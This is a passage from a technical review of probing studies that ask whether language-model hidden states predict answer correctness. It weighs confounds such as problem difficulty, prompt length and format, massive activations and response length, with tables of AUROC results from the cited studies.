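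| Tokens generated so far | Pooled AUROC | Within-problem AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.849 | 0.496 |
| 8 | 0.678 | 0.481 |
| 16 | 0.586 | 0.495 |
| 32 | 0.561 | 0.525 |
| 128 | 0.548 | 0.515 |
| 512 | 0.547 | 0.497 |

After four tokens, the pooled AUROC matches David's 0.84, but the same probe cannot distinguish correct from incorrect attempts at the same problem. The 95% interval for the within-problem AUROC is 0.466 to 0.527, so a useful average signal is unlikely. The pooled AUROC then falls quickly. Bulut attributes this pattern to information about the prompt that is still present in the first hidden states and fades as the response continues.

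The fading does not match David's data, in which the AUROC stayed around 0.8 for more than 100 tokens. The two studies used different models and problem sets, so the rebuilt probe's results do not establish what David's probe detected later in the response. They do show that a result like David's four-token AUROC can arise without any detectable difference between attempts.

A probe trained on all problems together might also miss a weak difference between attempts at the same problem, because differences between problems dominate its training data. Bulut therefore subtracted each problem's average hidden state and trained a new probe on what remained. The new probe's within-problem AUROC was 0.490 after four tokens, 0.556 after 32 and between 0.52 and 0.54 later.

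Separate probes for each of the 22 problems performed at chance on average after four tokens, but three problems had AUROCs of 0.92, 0.84 and 0.78. When Bulut shuffled the labels, the highest of the 22 values ranged from 0.53 to 0.76, so the first two results are clearly above that range and the third is only just above it. In the first two problems, the failed responses were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, apparently because the model sometimes answered without reasoning. The third problem showed no such difference.

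These three problems account for only 84 of the 2,178 failures, so they barely affect Bulut's average, which weights problems by their number of failures. There can evidently be an early warning of rare failures on problems that the model usually solves, but the common failures on hard problems showed none.

### The preregistered test

Bulut also tested early signals against a question-only baseline, and committed to the analysis before he saw the results. The baseline used the problem's difficulty level and topic, five simple measures of its text, and which of two small models was answering. He then added fifteen statistics from the first 512 tokens of the response, including measures of entropy and of the geometry of the hidden states. These statistics are closer to the activation statistics in this field than a trained probe is, because each has a fixed formula.

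Adding the statistics raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.85 on 33 attempts at held-out problems, a gain of 0.026 (95% interval −0.054 to +0.167). On a second outcome, whether the model could solve the problem from scratch with 4,096 tokens, adding them lowered the AUROC by 0.090 (interval for the change −0.213 to +0.033).

This is much weaker evidence than the within-problem result. The interval for the main outcome includes a gain of 0.16, which would matter in practice. Bulut had not set an equivalence margin, the limit below which a gain counts as negligible, so the test cannot establish that the early signals add nothing. For one of the two models, the baseline already ranked all 16 attempts perfectly, which left no room for improvement.

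The study has other limits. Bulut examined hidden states in small, quantized models, whose weights are stored at reduced precision, and those tests used only mathematical problems. In the rebuilt probe, the compressed model's most likely next token matched the recorded one 91 per cent of the time. Larger models could behave differently, as could hidden states at points where a response has just stated an intermediate answer.

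### Probes that use only the question

Several studies have measured hidden states before the model generates its first token. Any success they have in predicting accuracy must come from the problem, since the model has not yet begun its attempt. They still indicate whether hidden states contain more information about the model's chance of answering correctly than the wording of the question does.

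*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne et al., 2025) compared two predictors of whether a model would answer a question correctly, using six models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. The first scored questions along the direction from the average hidden state for failures to the average for successes, like the probe in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*. The second was a logistic regression on question embeddings, which are vectors from a separate OpenAI model that represent the meaning of a text. The researchers trained both on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions.

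On new TriviaQA questions, the embeddings did better for five of the six models. For Llama 3.1 8B, they reached an AUROC of 0.852, compared with 0.804 for the hidden states. The hidden states did better on unfamiliar kinds of questions. When the task was to name the country of a given city, they scored between 0.73 and 0.88, while the embeddings scored between 0.66 and 0.71. The hidden states seem to contain information about what each model knows that the embedding-based predictor did not carry over to new subjects. On GSM8K mathematics problems, the same direction was close to chance for most models, with AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.60.

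Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing Before Saying*, found a smaller advantage on mathematics. They selected equal numbers of solved and unsolved problems, so guessing would be right half the time. Before generation, probes on the hidden states of two models predicted success with 60 to 76.4 per cent accuracy. BERT, a separate language model that received only the text, reached 53.5 to 69.1 per cent. The probes' advantage ranged from 1.6 to 7.3 percentage points over six combinations of model and dataset.

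*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) compared its probes with question length and with TF-IDF, which represents a text by its words and gives rare words more weight. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with greedy decoding, the average AUROC over three mathematics benchmarks was 0.84 for the probe, 0.64 for TF-IDF and 0.61 for length. On programming problems, the probe's advantage over TF-IDF was smaller for one model (0.91 against 0.86), and TF-IDF was slightly ahead for another.

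The 0.20 advantage over TF-IDF comes entirely from information about the problem, so beating a text baseline in other studies does not show that a probe detected anything about the attempt. A baseline built from words or human difficulty ratings captures only part of what makes a problem hard for a particular model, and hidden states can supply some of the rest.

Lugoloobi and colleagues separated difficulty for humans from difficulty for the model, using American competition problems with records of student performance. Probe predictions had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with human difficulty, but only 0.40 to 0.64 with the model's own success rate. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model with adjustable reasoning effort, higher effort raised the success rate on mathematics from 86.6 to 92.0 per cent, while the AUROC of the linear probe fell from 0.78 to 0.64. The probe uses activations from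 the prompt, before any reasoning takes place, and with longer reasoning more of the outcome may be determined after that point.

The researchers also trained a probe for each of five models and used the probes' predictions to route problems among the models. On MATH, routing matched the strongest model's 92 per cent accuracy at about 70 per cent lower cost.

The relation between difficulty and an outcome can depend heavily on how a dataset was built. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues, 2026) used a difficulty probe to predict whether a model's correct answer would survive changes to the problem, such as rewording or an added contradiction. On competition problems, correct answers to easier problems were more likely to survive, and the prediction had an AUROC of 0.88. On MATH problems, the relation reversed and the AUROC was 0.35. An exploratory analysis traced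 most of the reversal to one type of rewriting, which the MATH dataset contained for 88 per cent of the easiest problems but only 45 per cent of the hardest.

### Signals that separate attempts at one problem

Once a response is under way, hidden states can differ between attempts, and some studies have found that these differences predict correctness.

In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) studied a model that applies the same 48 layers four times to every token. The task was to decide whether a statement follows from a few facts and rules. Kirin took the hidden states over the first 48 tokens and kept only responses that had not yet stated an answer. In a first experiment, a probe reached an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities the model gave to its own tokens.

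A second experiment, with 1,164 new questions, added facts about each question, such as its length and the number of reasoning steps it required, to the baseline. Most of the hidden states' apparent advantage then disappeared. The baseline reached 0.681 and the hidden states 0.683. Combining the two gave 0.734, a gain of 0.053 over the baseline, with an interval from −0.006 to 0.109.

In 73 held-out pairs of one correct and one incorrect response to the same question, the probe scored the correct response higher 74 per cent of the time (interval 64 to 83 per cent), compared with 52 per cent for the baseline. Problem difficulty cannot explain this result, because it is the same for both responses in a pair.

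A TF-IDF classifier that used the prompt and the same 48 tokens ranked 75 per cent of the pairs correctly, so the information was also present in the text. The probe was right in 76 per cent of the pairs where the incorrect response would state its answer first, and in 52 per cent of the others. It may have detected that the model was rushing to an answer, which would also be visible in the wording.

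Hidden states of finished responses can also separate correct attempts from incorrect ones. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* compared programs that passed their tests with programs that failed on the same task. To rule out broad differences in style, the researchers made small changes to code, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to". A probe of the hidden states still distinguished passing from failing versions, with AUROCs of 0.67 and 0.69 on two benchmarks. For complete responses, the model's own confidence was about as informative as the probe.

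| Study and task | Part of the response used | Within-problem AUROC | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulut, mathematics | First 4 tokens | 0.50 | 22 problems |
| Bulut, problem averages removed | First 32 tokens | 0.56 | 22 problems |
| Kirin, logic | First 48 tokens | 0.74 | 73 pairs |
| Kirin, logic, related model | First 32 tokens | 0.57 | 102 pairs |
| Kirin, GSM8K mathematics | First 96 tokens | 0.53 | 253 pairs |
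| *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, DiffuCoder | Whole program | 0.84 | 19 problems |
| *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Qwen2.5-Coder | Whole program | 0.68 | 56 problems |

The intervals for Kirin's second and third rows include chance, so the strong early result comes from one model on one type of task. Response length may partly explain the contrast with Bulut. Kirin's logic responses had at most 448 tokens, so the first 48 cover a substantial part of the reasoning. Responses in Bulut's dataset could reach about 32,000 tokens, and the first four or even 512 may come before anything that decides the outcome.

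In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) used a probe to predict errors. It reached an AUROC of 0.95 from complete responses and 0.79 from the first reasoning step alone, while a TF-IDF classifier on the text of that step reached 0.59. They interpreted the gap as the model's awareness of an error that it does not express in its text. However, the hidden state after the first step also contains information about the question, and Lugoloobi and colleagues' results show that probes using this information can beat a text classifier by a similar amount before reasoning starts.

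For complete responses, they did compare attempts at the same problem. They sampled five responses to each of 50 problems, and each model gave both correct and incorrect responses to between 13 and 24 of them. In four models, incorrect responses had higher average error scores, by 0.13 to 0.69 standard deviations. This corresponds to an AUROC of roughly 0.54 to 0.69 if the scores follow bell curves. In a fifth model, correct responses had the higher average, but this difference was based on 14 problems and was not statistically significant.

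Such a modest signal helps only a little in choosing among candidate responses. When Yuan and colleagues used the probe to pick one of 12 responses from Qwen2.5-3B, 62 per cent of the picks were correct, compared with 56 per cent for a random pick and 75 per cent for the most common answer. With Qwen2.5-7B, the probe did slightly worse than a random pick.

### Difficulty as part of the mechanism

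A prompt can affect the answer only through the model's hidden states, so some of these states must carry the effect of difficulty, even though the argument from difficulty treats difficulty as a common cause outside the model. If a model represents a problem as hard, and this representation leads it to guess or give up, the representation is a mediator. A probe that detects this representation detects part of the mechanism, even though the representation contains no information about individual attempts.

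Within-problem comparisons cannot rule out this possibility. Suppose the hard problem in the earlier example puts the model into a state that makes it fail nine times out of ten. The state causes the failures, but it is the same in all ten attempts, so its within-problem AUROC is 0.5. Bulut's 0.496 is evidence that the first hidden states don't predict how an attempt at a given problem will end, but the represented difficulty of the problem could still lower accuracy.

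Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found a hint that models may use a representation of confidence. Some models answered "I don't know" to some questions, although the prompt asked for a specific answer. The activations for these questions lay at the low end of the correctness direction, below those for questions the models answered wrongly. A representation of low confidence could cause the model to abstain, but the same pattern would appear if a question's unfamiliarity separately affected its position along the direction and the model's response.

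Represented difficulty is also less closely tied to failure than the reply requires. How hard people find a problem remained easy to decode from GPT-OSS-20B at every level of reasoning effort, although the model solved many problems that people find hard. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that the model wrote longer responses to problems that people find harder. If the model uses this representation, it may use it to put more effort into hard problems, which could raise accuracy.

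Two studies have intervened directly on models' internal representations of problem difficulty. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) trained a probe on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to predict how difficult problems are for humans, then shifted the model's hidden states along the probe's direction while it worked on MATH-500. A strong shift towards "easier" raised accuracy on easy, medium and hard problems. Shifts towards "harder" mostly lowered it.

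One would expect this result if represented difficulty affects accuracy, but the shift also changed how the model responded. In one example, the unmodified model repeated a single word until it reached the length limit, while the shifted model wrote code and found the correct answer. On most problems, responses became shorter and contained more code. The gain may therefore come from less repetition or more code, whether or not the model came to represent the problems as easier.

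In a preregistered test on Qwen3.5-4B, Ishraq and colleagues shifted the prompt's hidden states on 60 problems by two standard deviations along the difficulty direction at layer 15. Their probe measured difficulty by the number of tokens a model needs for a problem. The shift moved the probe's estimates at later layers as intended but did not change the length of the model's reasoning. They tested only one layer and one strength. Difficulty in these models is spread over some 20 to 50 dimensions, so a shift along one direction may have left most of the representation intact. The test also measured reasoning length, not accuracy, so it does not directly contradict the improvement that Lugoloobi and Russell found.

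## Prompt length and answer format

Two equally hard problems can produce different hidden states if one prompt is longer or asks for a different kind of answer. Length and format can also change measured accuracy, so they can make an activation statistic correlate with accuracy even among problems of equal difficulty. This matters for three experiments in which Jin and colleagues changed the prompt to make a task harder or less familiar, because each change also altered the prompt's length or format.

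### Effects on the last hidden state

At the last prompt token, each attention head computes a weighted average of information from all the tokens so far. The weights sum to one, and the weight on a relevant token is

$$a^* = \frac{e^{s^*}}{e^{s^*} + \sum_j e^{s_j}},$$

where $s^*$ is the attention score of that token and $s_j$ are the scores of the others. Every added token enlarges the denominator, but by an amount that depends on its score. Suppose $e^{s^*}$ is 100 and 100 other tokens contribute 1 each, so that the relevant token gets half the attention. Adding 800 more tokens of the same kind cuts its share to 10 per cent. Adding just eight tokens that contribute 100 each has the same effect, so a short passage that resembles the relevant one can draw away as much attention as a long neutral one.

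The last hidden state also depends on the final token, because the model forms that state by repeatedly updating the token's initial vector. A prompt that ends in a colon therefore starts from a different vector than one that ends in "are". Padding changes the final token's position, which can affect its attention scores.

The last hidden state determines the next-token probabilities, so it depends on the kind of answer requested. In their multiple-choice prompt, Jin and colleagues ask for only a letter. In their mathematics prompt, they ask for the final answer at the end, so a response may begin with an ordinary word such as "To". Any difference in sparsity between the two tasks may therefore be due to the first token of the response.

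### Effects on measured accuracy

The chance of guessing correctly depends on the number of options. If a model can answer 40 per cent of the questions correctly without guessing and guesses the rest at random, its expected accuracy with *n* options is 0.4 + 0.6/*n*. This is 46 per cent with 10 options, 44 per cent with 15 and 43 per cent with 20, although the share it can answer without guessing stays the same.

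Measured accuracy also falls when the grading program fails to recognize a correct answer. Jin and colleagues list a prompt that requests "ONLY a single letter: True or False", which is contradictory because True and False are words. A model might reply "T", and a grader that accepts only "True" would mark this wrong. If 70 per cent of answers are correct but the grader misses one in ten of the correct ones, measured accuracy is 63 per cent. Reporting the share of unreadable answers separately would reveal the problem.

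A statistic that only recognizes the format can predict correctness if accuracy differs between formats. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-14B 250 questions from each of three benchmarks. It answered 73.2 per cent correctly on LogiQA, 93.6 per cent on ARC-Challenge and 91.2 per cent on αNLI. At these rates, a score based only on which benchmark a question came from would predict correctness with an AUROC of 0.69. The benchmarks differ in difficulty, wording and number of options, so the contribution of each difference to this figure cannot be separated.

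### How strongly format shifts hidden states

Sahoo and colleagues used the same questions to test whether hidden states distinguish deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning. A probe at the last prompt token identified the reasoning type with 100 per cent accuracy. After they removed the linear effects of benchmark, number of options and response length, accuracy fell to 33.5 per cent, about chance. They concluded that format explained the entire separation.

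However, the fall was practically guaranteed. Each type of reasoning came from a single benchmark, so removing the benchmark's identity also removed the label that the probe had to predict. Comparing the two benchmarks with four options is more informative. The probe still separated them almost perfectly, so it did not depend on the number of options alone.

Putting the same content into several formats avoids this problem. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) examined probes that distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones. When the researchers rewrote ordinary prompts in a benchmark format, such as multiple choice, the probe labelled 94.5 per cent of them as tests. Giving the prompts an academic tone without the benchmark structure had almost no effect. After training on pairs that separated format from purpose, the probe mislabelled only 7.2 per cent of the rewritten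 prompts.

Irrelevant additions to a prompt can shift the last token's hidden state more than relevant ones. *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?* (2026) measured this shift in Qwen3.6 as a cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Adding a programming problem's original tests to its description shifted the hidden state by 0.0185 on average, while adding irrelevant tests shifted it by 0.0386. These distances correspond to angles of about 11 and 16 degrees. A large shift is therefore not evidence that the model received useful information.

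A change in prompt format can also weaken a probe that works well on the prompts it was trained on. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), one probe's AUROC fell by 8.1 points when the researchers reduced the prompt to little more than the question and its answer options.

*Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) uses the same-content design to study correctness directly. It presents 60 clinical cases to Gemma 3 4B in several answer formats. Probes use the last-token hidden state in one format to predict which cases will switch between right and wrong answers in another. Another condition moves the formatting instructions to the start of the prompt to check whether the probes' signal depends on their position.

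### Massive activations

A single coordinate can be large enough to determine a sparsity score almost alone. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) define a "massive activation" in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* as a coordinate whose absolute value exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median of its hidden state. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest was 2,622 and the median was 0.2.

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports values of about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, one of the models that Jin and colleagues used. If one of 1,536 coordinates is 8,000 and all the others are 5, that one coordinate carries 99.9 per cent of the energy. Top-k energy would then barely change when the rest of the vector changed. In Llama-3-8B, the largest values are only 30 to 40. The same formula can therefore measure quite different things in the two models.

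How much massive activations affect a study depends on which tokens it measures. They occur on the first token of a text and, in some models, on periods, newlines or words such as "and". If a study measures the final token at a middle layer, a prompt that ends in a newline could therefore have a much higher Top-k energy than the same prompt ending in a word. Keeping the final token fixed removes this difference, and chat templates often do so by ending every prompt with the same marker.

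Averaging over all tokens creates a different problem, because it makes the result depend on prompt length. Suppose the first token's hidden state has a norm of 8,000 and every other token's has a norm of 100. The average is 258 for a prompt of 50 tokens and 116 for a prompt of 500. If longer prompts also lead to more errors, a lower average norm will correlate with lower accuracy, even though the individual tokens' norms are the same in both prompts.

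Massive activations can be essential to a model and still contain almost no information about a particular problem. When Sun and colleagues set four of them to zero in LLaMA2-7B, average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 68.95 to 36.75 per cent. When they set the same four activations to their average values, accuracy was 68.94 per cent. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* that the first token's hidden state in Qwen3-4B is nearly the same for every input once the massive activation has appeared. A value that hardly varies between problems cannot explain why the model solves some and fails on others.

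Not every model depends on massive activations. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) set these activations to zero and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Perplexity rose from 7.3 to 18,441 in LLaMA-3.2-3B, but only from 4.9 to 5.3 in Falcon-2-11B.

Extreme coordinates can also distort the effective rank of a collection of hidden states. In *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026), one direction carried 99.5 per cent of the variance at a middle layer of a healthy model, and the effective rank was 1.06 out of a possible 1,024. Rescaling every token's hidden state to the same size raised it to 309. Rescaling does not change the Top-k energy of a single vector, so researchers would have to correct that measure by leaving out the extreme coordinates or standardizing each coordinate across prompts.

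### Outlier dimensions in the last layer

Massive activations shrink in the last few layers, so they probably do not explain the main results of Jin and colleagues. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) found no massive activations in the last layer of eight models. They did find outlier dimensions there, which are coordinates with extreme values for at least half of all inputs. Each model had between 4 and 38 outlier dimensions, out of several thousand coordinates.

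In most of the models, the outlier dimensions favour frequent words. When Macocco and colleagues set all other coordinates of the last layer to zero, Pythia-12B predicted "the" for 15,272 of 50,000 texts. A model can predict a less common word only when the other coordinates outweigh the outliers.

This suggests that answer format could affect sparsity. The outlier dimensions may account for more of the energy when a response is likely to begin with a common word than when it has to begin with a particular letter or number. The study did not measure Top-k energy, so the size of any such effect is unknown. Researchers could estimate it by asking for the same answer in several formats and recording the frequency of the first token.

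### From 10 to 20 answer options

Jin and colleagues added five or ten wrong options to the ten-option questions of MMLU-Pro, a benchmark that covers 14 academic fields. In Qwen2.5-3B, average sparsity rose with each increase in the number of options, and it did so in nearly every field. The question and the closing instruction stayed the same, so differences in topic, wording or final words cannot explain the rise.

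Besides changing the difficulty, the added options lengthened the prompt, lowered the odds of a correct guess and introduced new answer letters. The new letters can affect the next-token probabilities even if the options are absurd. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *Llama See, Llama Do* that language models assign a higher probability to any token that has already appeared in the prompt, even a random one.

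Four versions of each question would separate these influences:

| Version | Added text | Answer letters | Added plausible wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 10 options | No | A–J | 0 |
| 10 options and neutral padding | Yes | A–J | 0 |
| 20 options, 10 obviously wrong | Yes | A–T | 0 |
| 20 options, all plausible | Yes | A–T | 10 |

The padding should come before the question, so that the end of the prompt stays the same, and all three longer versions should have the same number of tokens. If sparsity rises as much with obviously wrong options as with plausible ones, the difficulty of choosing between plausible answers does not explain the increase. If it rises only with plausible options, Jin and colleagues' preferred explanation becomes much stronger.

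Some of the added options are already easy to reject. One example question asks for the greatest negative number in a set, and the added options include the positive numbers 1, 4 and 125. Comparing such questions with those whose added options are all plausible would be a partial test and would require no new prompts.

### Contexts of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens

LongReason is a benchmark that places the same reasoning question in background texts of different lengths. Jin and colleagues tested contexts of 8,000, 16,000, 32,000 and 64,000 tokens. Longer contexts produced sparser hidden states in the final layers, while the middle layers changed little. Because the question and answer format stay the same, the experiment is good evidence that extending the context increases sparsity. But longer contexts also contain more distracting material, so the increase in sparsity could come from the number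 of tokens, the distractions or the greater difficulty of the task.

Padding prompts with neutral text would help to separate the effect of length from that of distraction, but the choice of padding matters. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on mathematics, question answering and programming. Their performance fell by 13.9 to 85 per cent as inputs grew, even when the models could retrieve all the relevant information. It also fell when the researchers used whitespace as padding or masked the extra tokens so that the models could not attend to them.

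Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, challenges the use of masking to test the effect of prompt length. His main task was to retrieve a four-digit code from a long text. With 32,000 tokens of visible neutral text, such as random words, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right 96 to 99 per cent of the time. When he masked the same text but kept the positions of the other tokens, accuracy fell to between 48 and 54 per cent. He attributes the drop to long gaps in position that did not occur in the model's training. When the padding instead consisted of statements about other codes, some of which contradicted the correct one, accuracy at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens was only 11 to 21 per cent.

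Retrieval is simpler than the reasoning that LongReason requires. On MMLU, a benchmark of knowledge and reasoning questions, the same model scored 59.1 per cent without padding. With padding up to 4,096 tokens, it scored 57.5 per cent with neutral text, 53.9 per cent with masked text and 36.0 per cent with whitespace. Visible neutral text is therefore the best control of the three, although it may have a larger effect on reasoning at 64,000 tokens.

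One series of LongReason prompts could add only neutral text, and another could stay at 64,000 tokens but replace neutral passages with distracting ones. If adding neutral text increases sparsity without lowering accuracy, length itself affects sparsity. If sparsity rises only with distracting passages, length is a poor explanation for the rise.

Liu's results also show how such a design can affect a correlation. In the retrieval task, he measured the share of attention on the correct statement, another activation statistic. The logarithm of this share accounted for 35 to 58 per cent of the variance in the model's loss, compared with 2 to 8 per cent for the logarithm of length. Among contexts without contradictory statements, it accounted for only 2 to 10 per cent. Much of the overall relation therefore depends on the contradictions, which lower both attention to the correct statement and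 accuracy. Attention could be the mechanism, but Liu did not intervene on it and describes his evidence as predictive.

### A single random word

In a third experiment, Jin and colleagues used the design of Niu and colleagues, placing different contexts before simple factual questions such as "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are". The table gives the average sparsity for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

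| Context | Example | Top-5% energy | Top-10% energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related | On the inside, bananas are white. | 0.572 | 0.672 |
| Irrelevant | The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | 0.582 | 0.677 |
| Counterfactual | On the inside, bananas are green. | 0.598 | 0.694 |
| Random | Promotion | 0.760 | 0.820 |

The paper also reports effective ranks, but they do not fit its formula. For the related context, a Top-10% energy of 0.672 implies an average effective rank below 0.5, but the paper reports 0.6715, which matches the Top-10% energy after rounding.

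Jin and colleagues attribute the high sparsity of the random context to its distance from the training data. But the random context is also the only one that is a single word rather than a complete sentence with a period, which makes the prompt shorter. Longer prompts were sparser in the LongReason experiment, whereas here the shortest prompt is by far the sparsest, so no simple rule about length explains both results.

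Difficulty does not explain the pattern well either. Niu and colleagues measured the probability of the correct answer in five other models. In Llama-3.1-8B, it was 0.47 after a related context, 0.35 after an irrelevant one and 0.34 after a random word. The probability falls most between related and irrelevant contexts, but Top-5% energy in Qwen2.5-1.5B rises by only 0.01 there. Between irrelevant and random contexts, the energy rises by 0.18 but the probability hardly changes. The probability falls in a similar way in three of the other four models, while in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the two drops are about equal, at 0.09 and 0.10. A proper test would measure both quantities in the same model.

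Two more contexts would help isolate the cause. The first is a single related word, such as "Asia" before a question about the location of Greece, which keeps the context at one word but makes it relevant. The second is a meaningless string of random words as long as the related sentence. If the related word gives a Top-5% energy near 0.76 and the random string gives one near 0.57, the form of the context explains the result better than its unfamiliarity. The question ends in the same words in every condition, so the final token is not a confound.

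### Prompt length and code correctness

When prompt length varies naturally, researchers can adjust for it statistically. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, tested whether the hidden state at the last prompt token predicts if Qwen3-4B will write a correct program. The model solved 40.1 per cent of 444 programming tasks on its first attempt.

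Prompt length alone predicted success with an AUROC of 0.657. To remove its influence from the probe, Di Cicco used residualization. For each of the 2,560 coordinates, he fitted a straight line that predicts its value from the number of prompt tokens *n*, and kept only the remainder:

$$\tilde{h}_j = h_j - (a_j + b_j n).$$

He fitted these lines on the training tasks and applied them to the held-out tasks. The adjustment lowered the probe's AUROC from 0.881 to 0.842.

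A straight-line fit removes only the linear effect of prompt length, so the adjusted hidden states may still contain information about length. That information is unlikely to explain the result of 0.842, because three nonlinear models that used only prompt length did no better than 0.657.

However, the drop of 0.039 is not a clean measure of confounding. Harder problems may have longer task descriptions, in which case the adjustment also removed some information about difficulty. The result after adjustment can still reflect difficulty, because the tasks ranged from easy to hard and Di Cicco did not control for this. Each program also had a limit of 1,024 tokens, so the probe may have partly predicted which tasks need longer programs.

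Di Cicco also asked whether the change in hidden states between a failed attempt and its repair predicts a successful repair. Of the 266 tasks the model failed at first, it solved only 14 on the second attempt and 6 more on later ones. He judged these successes too few to estimate a direction in 2,560 dimensions and drew no conclusion about whether a repair signal exists.

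## The number of generated tokens

Responses to the same prompt may vary in length from 500 tokens to 15,000. Harder problems tend to get longer responses, and longer responses tend to be wrong more often. An activation statistic that rises or falls with the number of generated tokens will therefore correlate with both difficulty and accuracy. Many statistics computed over a whole response change with its length simply because of how they are calculated.

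### Random walks and sums over tokens

Directness, the straight-line distance divided by the path length, falls as a random path gets longer. Suppose each new token moves the hidden state by a step $s_i$ of fixed length *s* in a random direction. After *n* steps, the squared distance from the start is

$$\Big\|\sum_i s_i\Big\|^2 = \sum_i \|s_i\|^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} s_i \cdot s_j \approx n s^2,$$

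because the products of steps in unrelated directions average out to zero. The straight-line distance is then about $s\sqrt{n}$, while the path has length $ns$, so

$$\text{directness} \approx \frac{s\sqrt{n}}{ns} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The formula gives 0.10 at 100 steps and 0.01 at 10,000. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random directions are almost perpendicular, so even a single walk usually stays within a few per cent of the predicted value.

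A random walk may understate the effect, because real hidden states do not drift without limit. If the hidden states scatter independently around a fixed centre, the first and last are about as far apart as any two consecutive states, so directness is about 1/*n*.

| Path of the hidden states | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Random walk | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
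| Scatter around a fixed centre | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |

The number of steps also depends on how often a study samples the hidden states. A random walk of 10,000 steps has a directness of 0.03 instead of 0.01 if researchers record only every tenth state.

A sum over tokens grows with the length of the response. If the average norm is 50, the norms add up to 100,000 for a 2,000-token response and 400,000 for an 8,000-token response. The shorter response would need an average norm of 200 to match.

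Dividing a summed statistic by the number of tokens removes its growth with response length, but the average can still correlate with length for other reasons. For example, a model that gets stuck repeating a phrase produces a long response in which the hidden states change little from one repetition to the next. The average change per token is then low, and the answer is probably wrong.

### Response length as a predictor of correctness

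Response length alone can predict correctness about as well as many probes of hidden states. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports AUROCs between 0.838 and 0.929 for response length on MATH-500, across eight models. Models trained for extended reasoning averaged 0.872, about the same as the 0.878 average for the others. The study attributes the high AUROCs to the wide range of difficulty in MATH-500, which response length tracks. Outside the original domain, the AUROC fell by between 0.079 and 0.220.

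*U-Space* (2026) found that the median incorrect response was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median correct response across all four benchmarks it examined. The lengths of correct and incorrect responses overlapped substantially.

The relationship between length and accuracy can also reverse. On two problems in Bulut's analysis, failed responses were much shorter than successful ones. A limit on response length tends to make failed responses longer on average, because a response that reaches the limit before it states an answer counts as wrong. Studies should therefore report how many responses hit the limit.

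### Directness before and after a length correction

Ecologists who track animals have long known that longer paths are less direct. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) examined the same effect in language models in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*. They used 500 competitive-programming problems with ratings from the website Codeforces, 500 MATH problems and 500 logic puzzles from SATBench. Solving a SATBench puzzle means deciding whether 4 to 45 logical conditions can all be true at once, a task known as Boolean satisfiability.

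The researchers compared six reasoning models with matched models that had ordinary instruction training. One baseline served in two pairs, so the study covered eleven models. Each model answered every problem five times. The researchers recorded the hidden state in five layers at every tenth token of the response, stopping before the final answer.

To put difficulty on a continuous scale, they fitted a Rasch model to the results of 32 language models, separately for each type of problem. It gives each model an ability $\theta_j$ and each problem a difficulty $b_i$:

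$$P(\text{model } j \text{ solves problem } i) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_j - b_i)}}.$$

A model solves a problem half the time when its ability equals the problem's difficulty. The fitted difficulties had rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.56 with existing measures of difficulty, such as Codeforces ratings and MATH levels.

For every model and layer, they then predicted a problem's average directness from the logarithm of its average response length *N*:

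$$D_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log N_i + \varepsilon_i.$$

The remainder $\varepsilon_i$ is positive if the path was more direct than the fit predicts for its length. The corrected result is the rank correlation between this remainder and difficulty.

On programming problems, the median correlation for reasoning models was −0.73 before the correction and +0.41 after it. Hidden states seem to take a more roundabout path on harder problems in the raw data, but a more direct one in the corrected data. The table gives the corrected medians for all responses, and for correct and incorrect responses separately.

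| Problems and models | All responses | Correct only | Incorrect only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, reasoning models | +0.41 | +0.40 | +0.10 |
| Programming, baselines | −0.04 | −0.11 | 0.00 |
| Mathematics, reasoning models | +0.05 | +0.03 | −0.02 |
| Mathematics, baselines | −0.11 | +0.05 | −0.03 |
| Satisfiability, reasoning models | +0.26 | +0.51 | +0.31 |
| Satisfiability, baselines | +0.24 | +0.23 | +0.16 |

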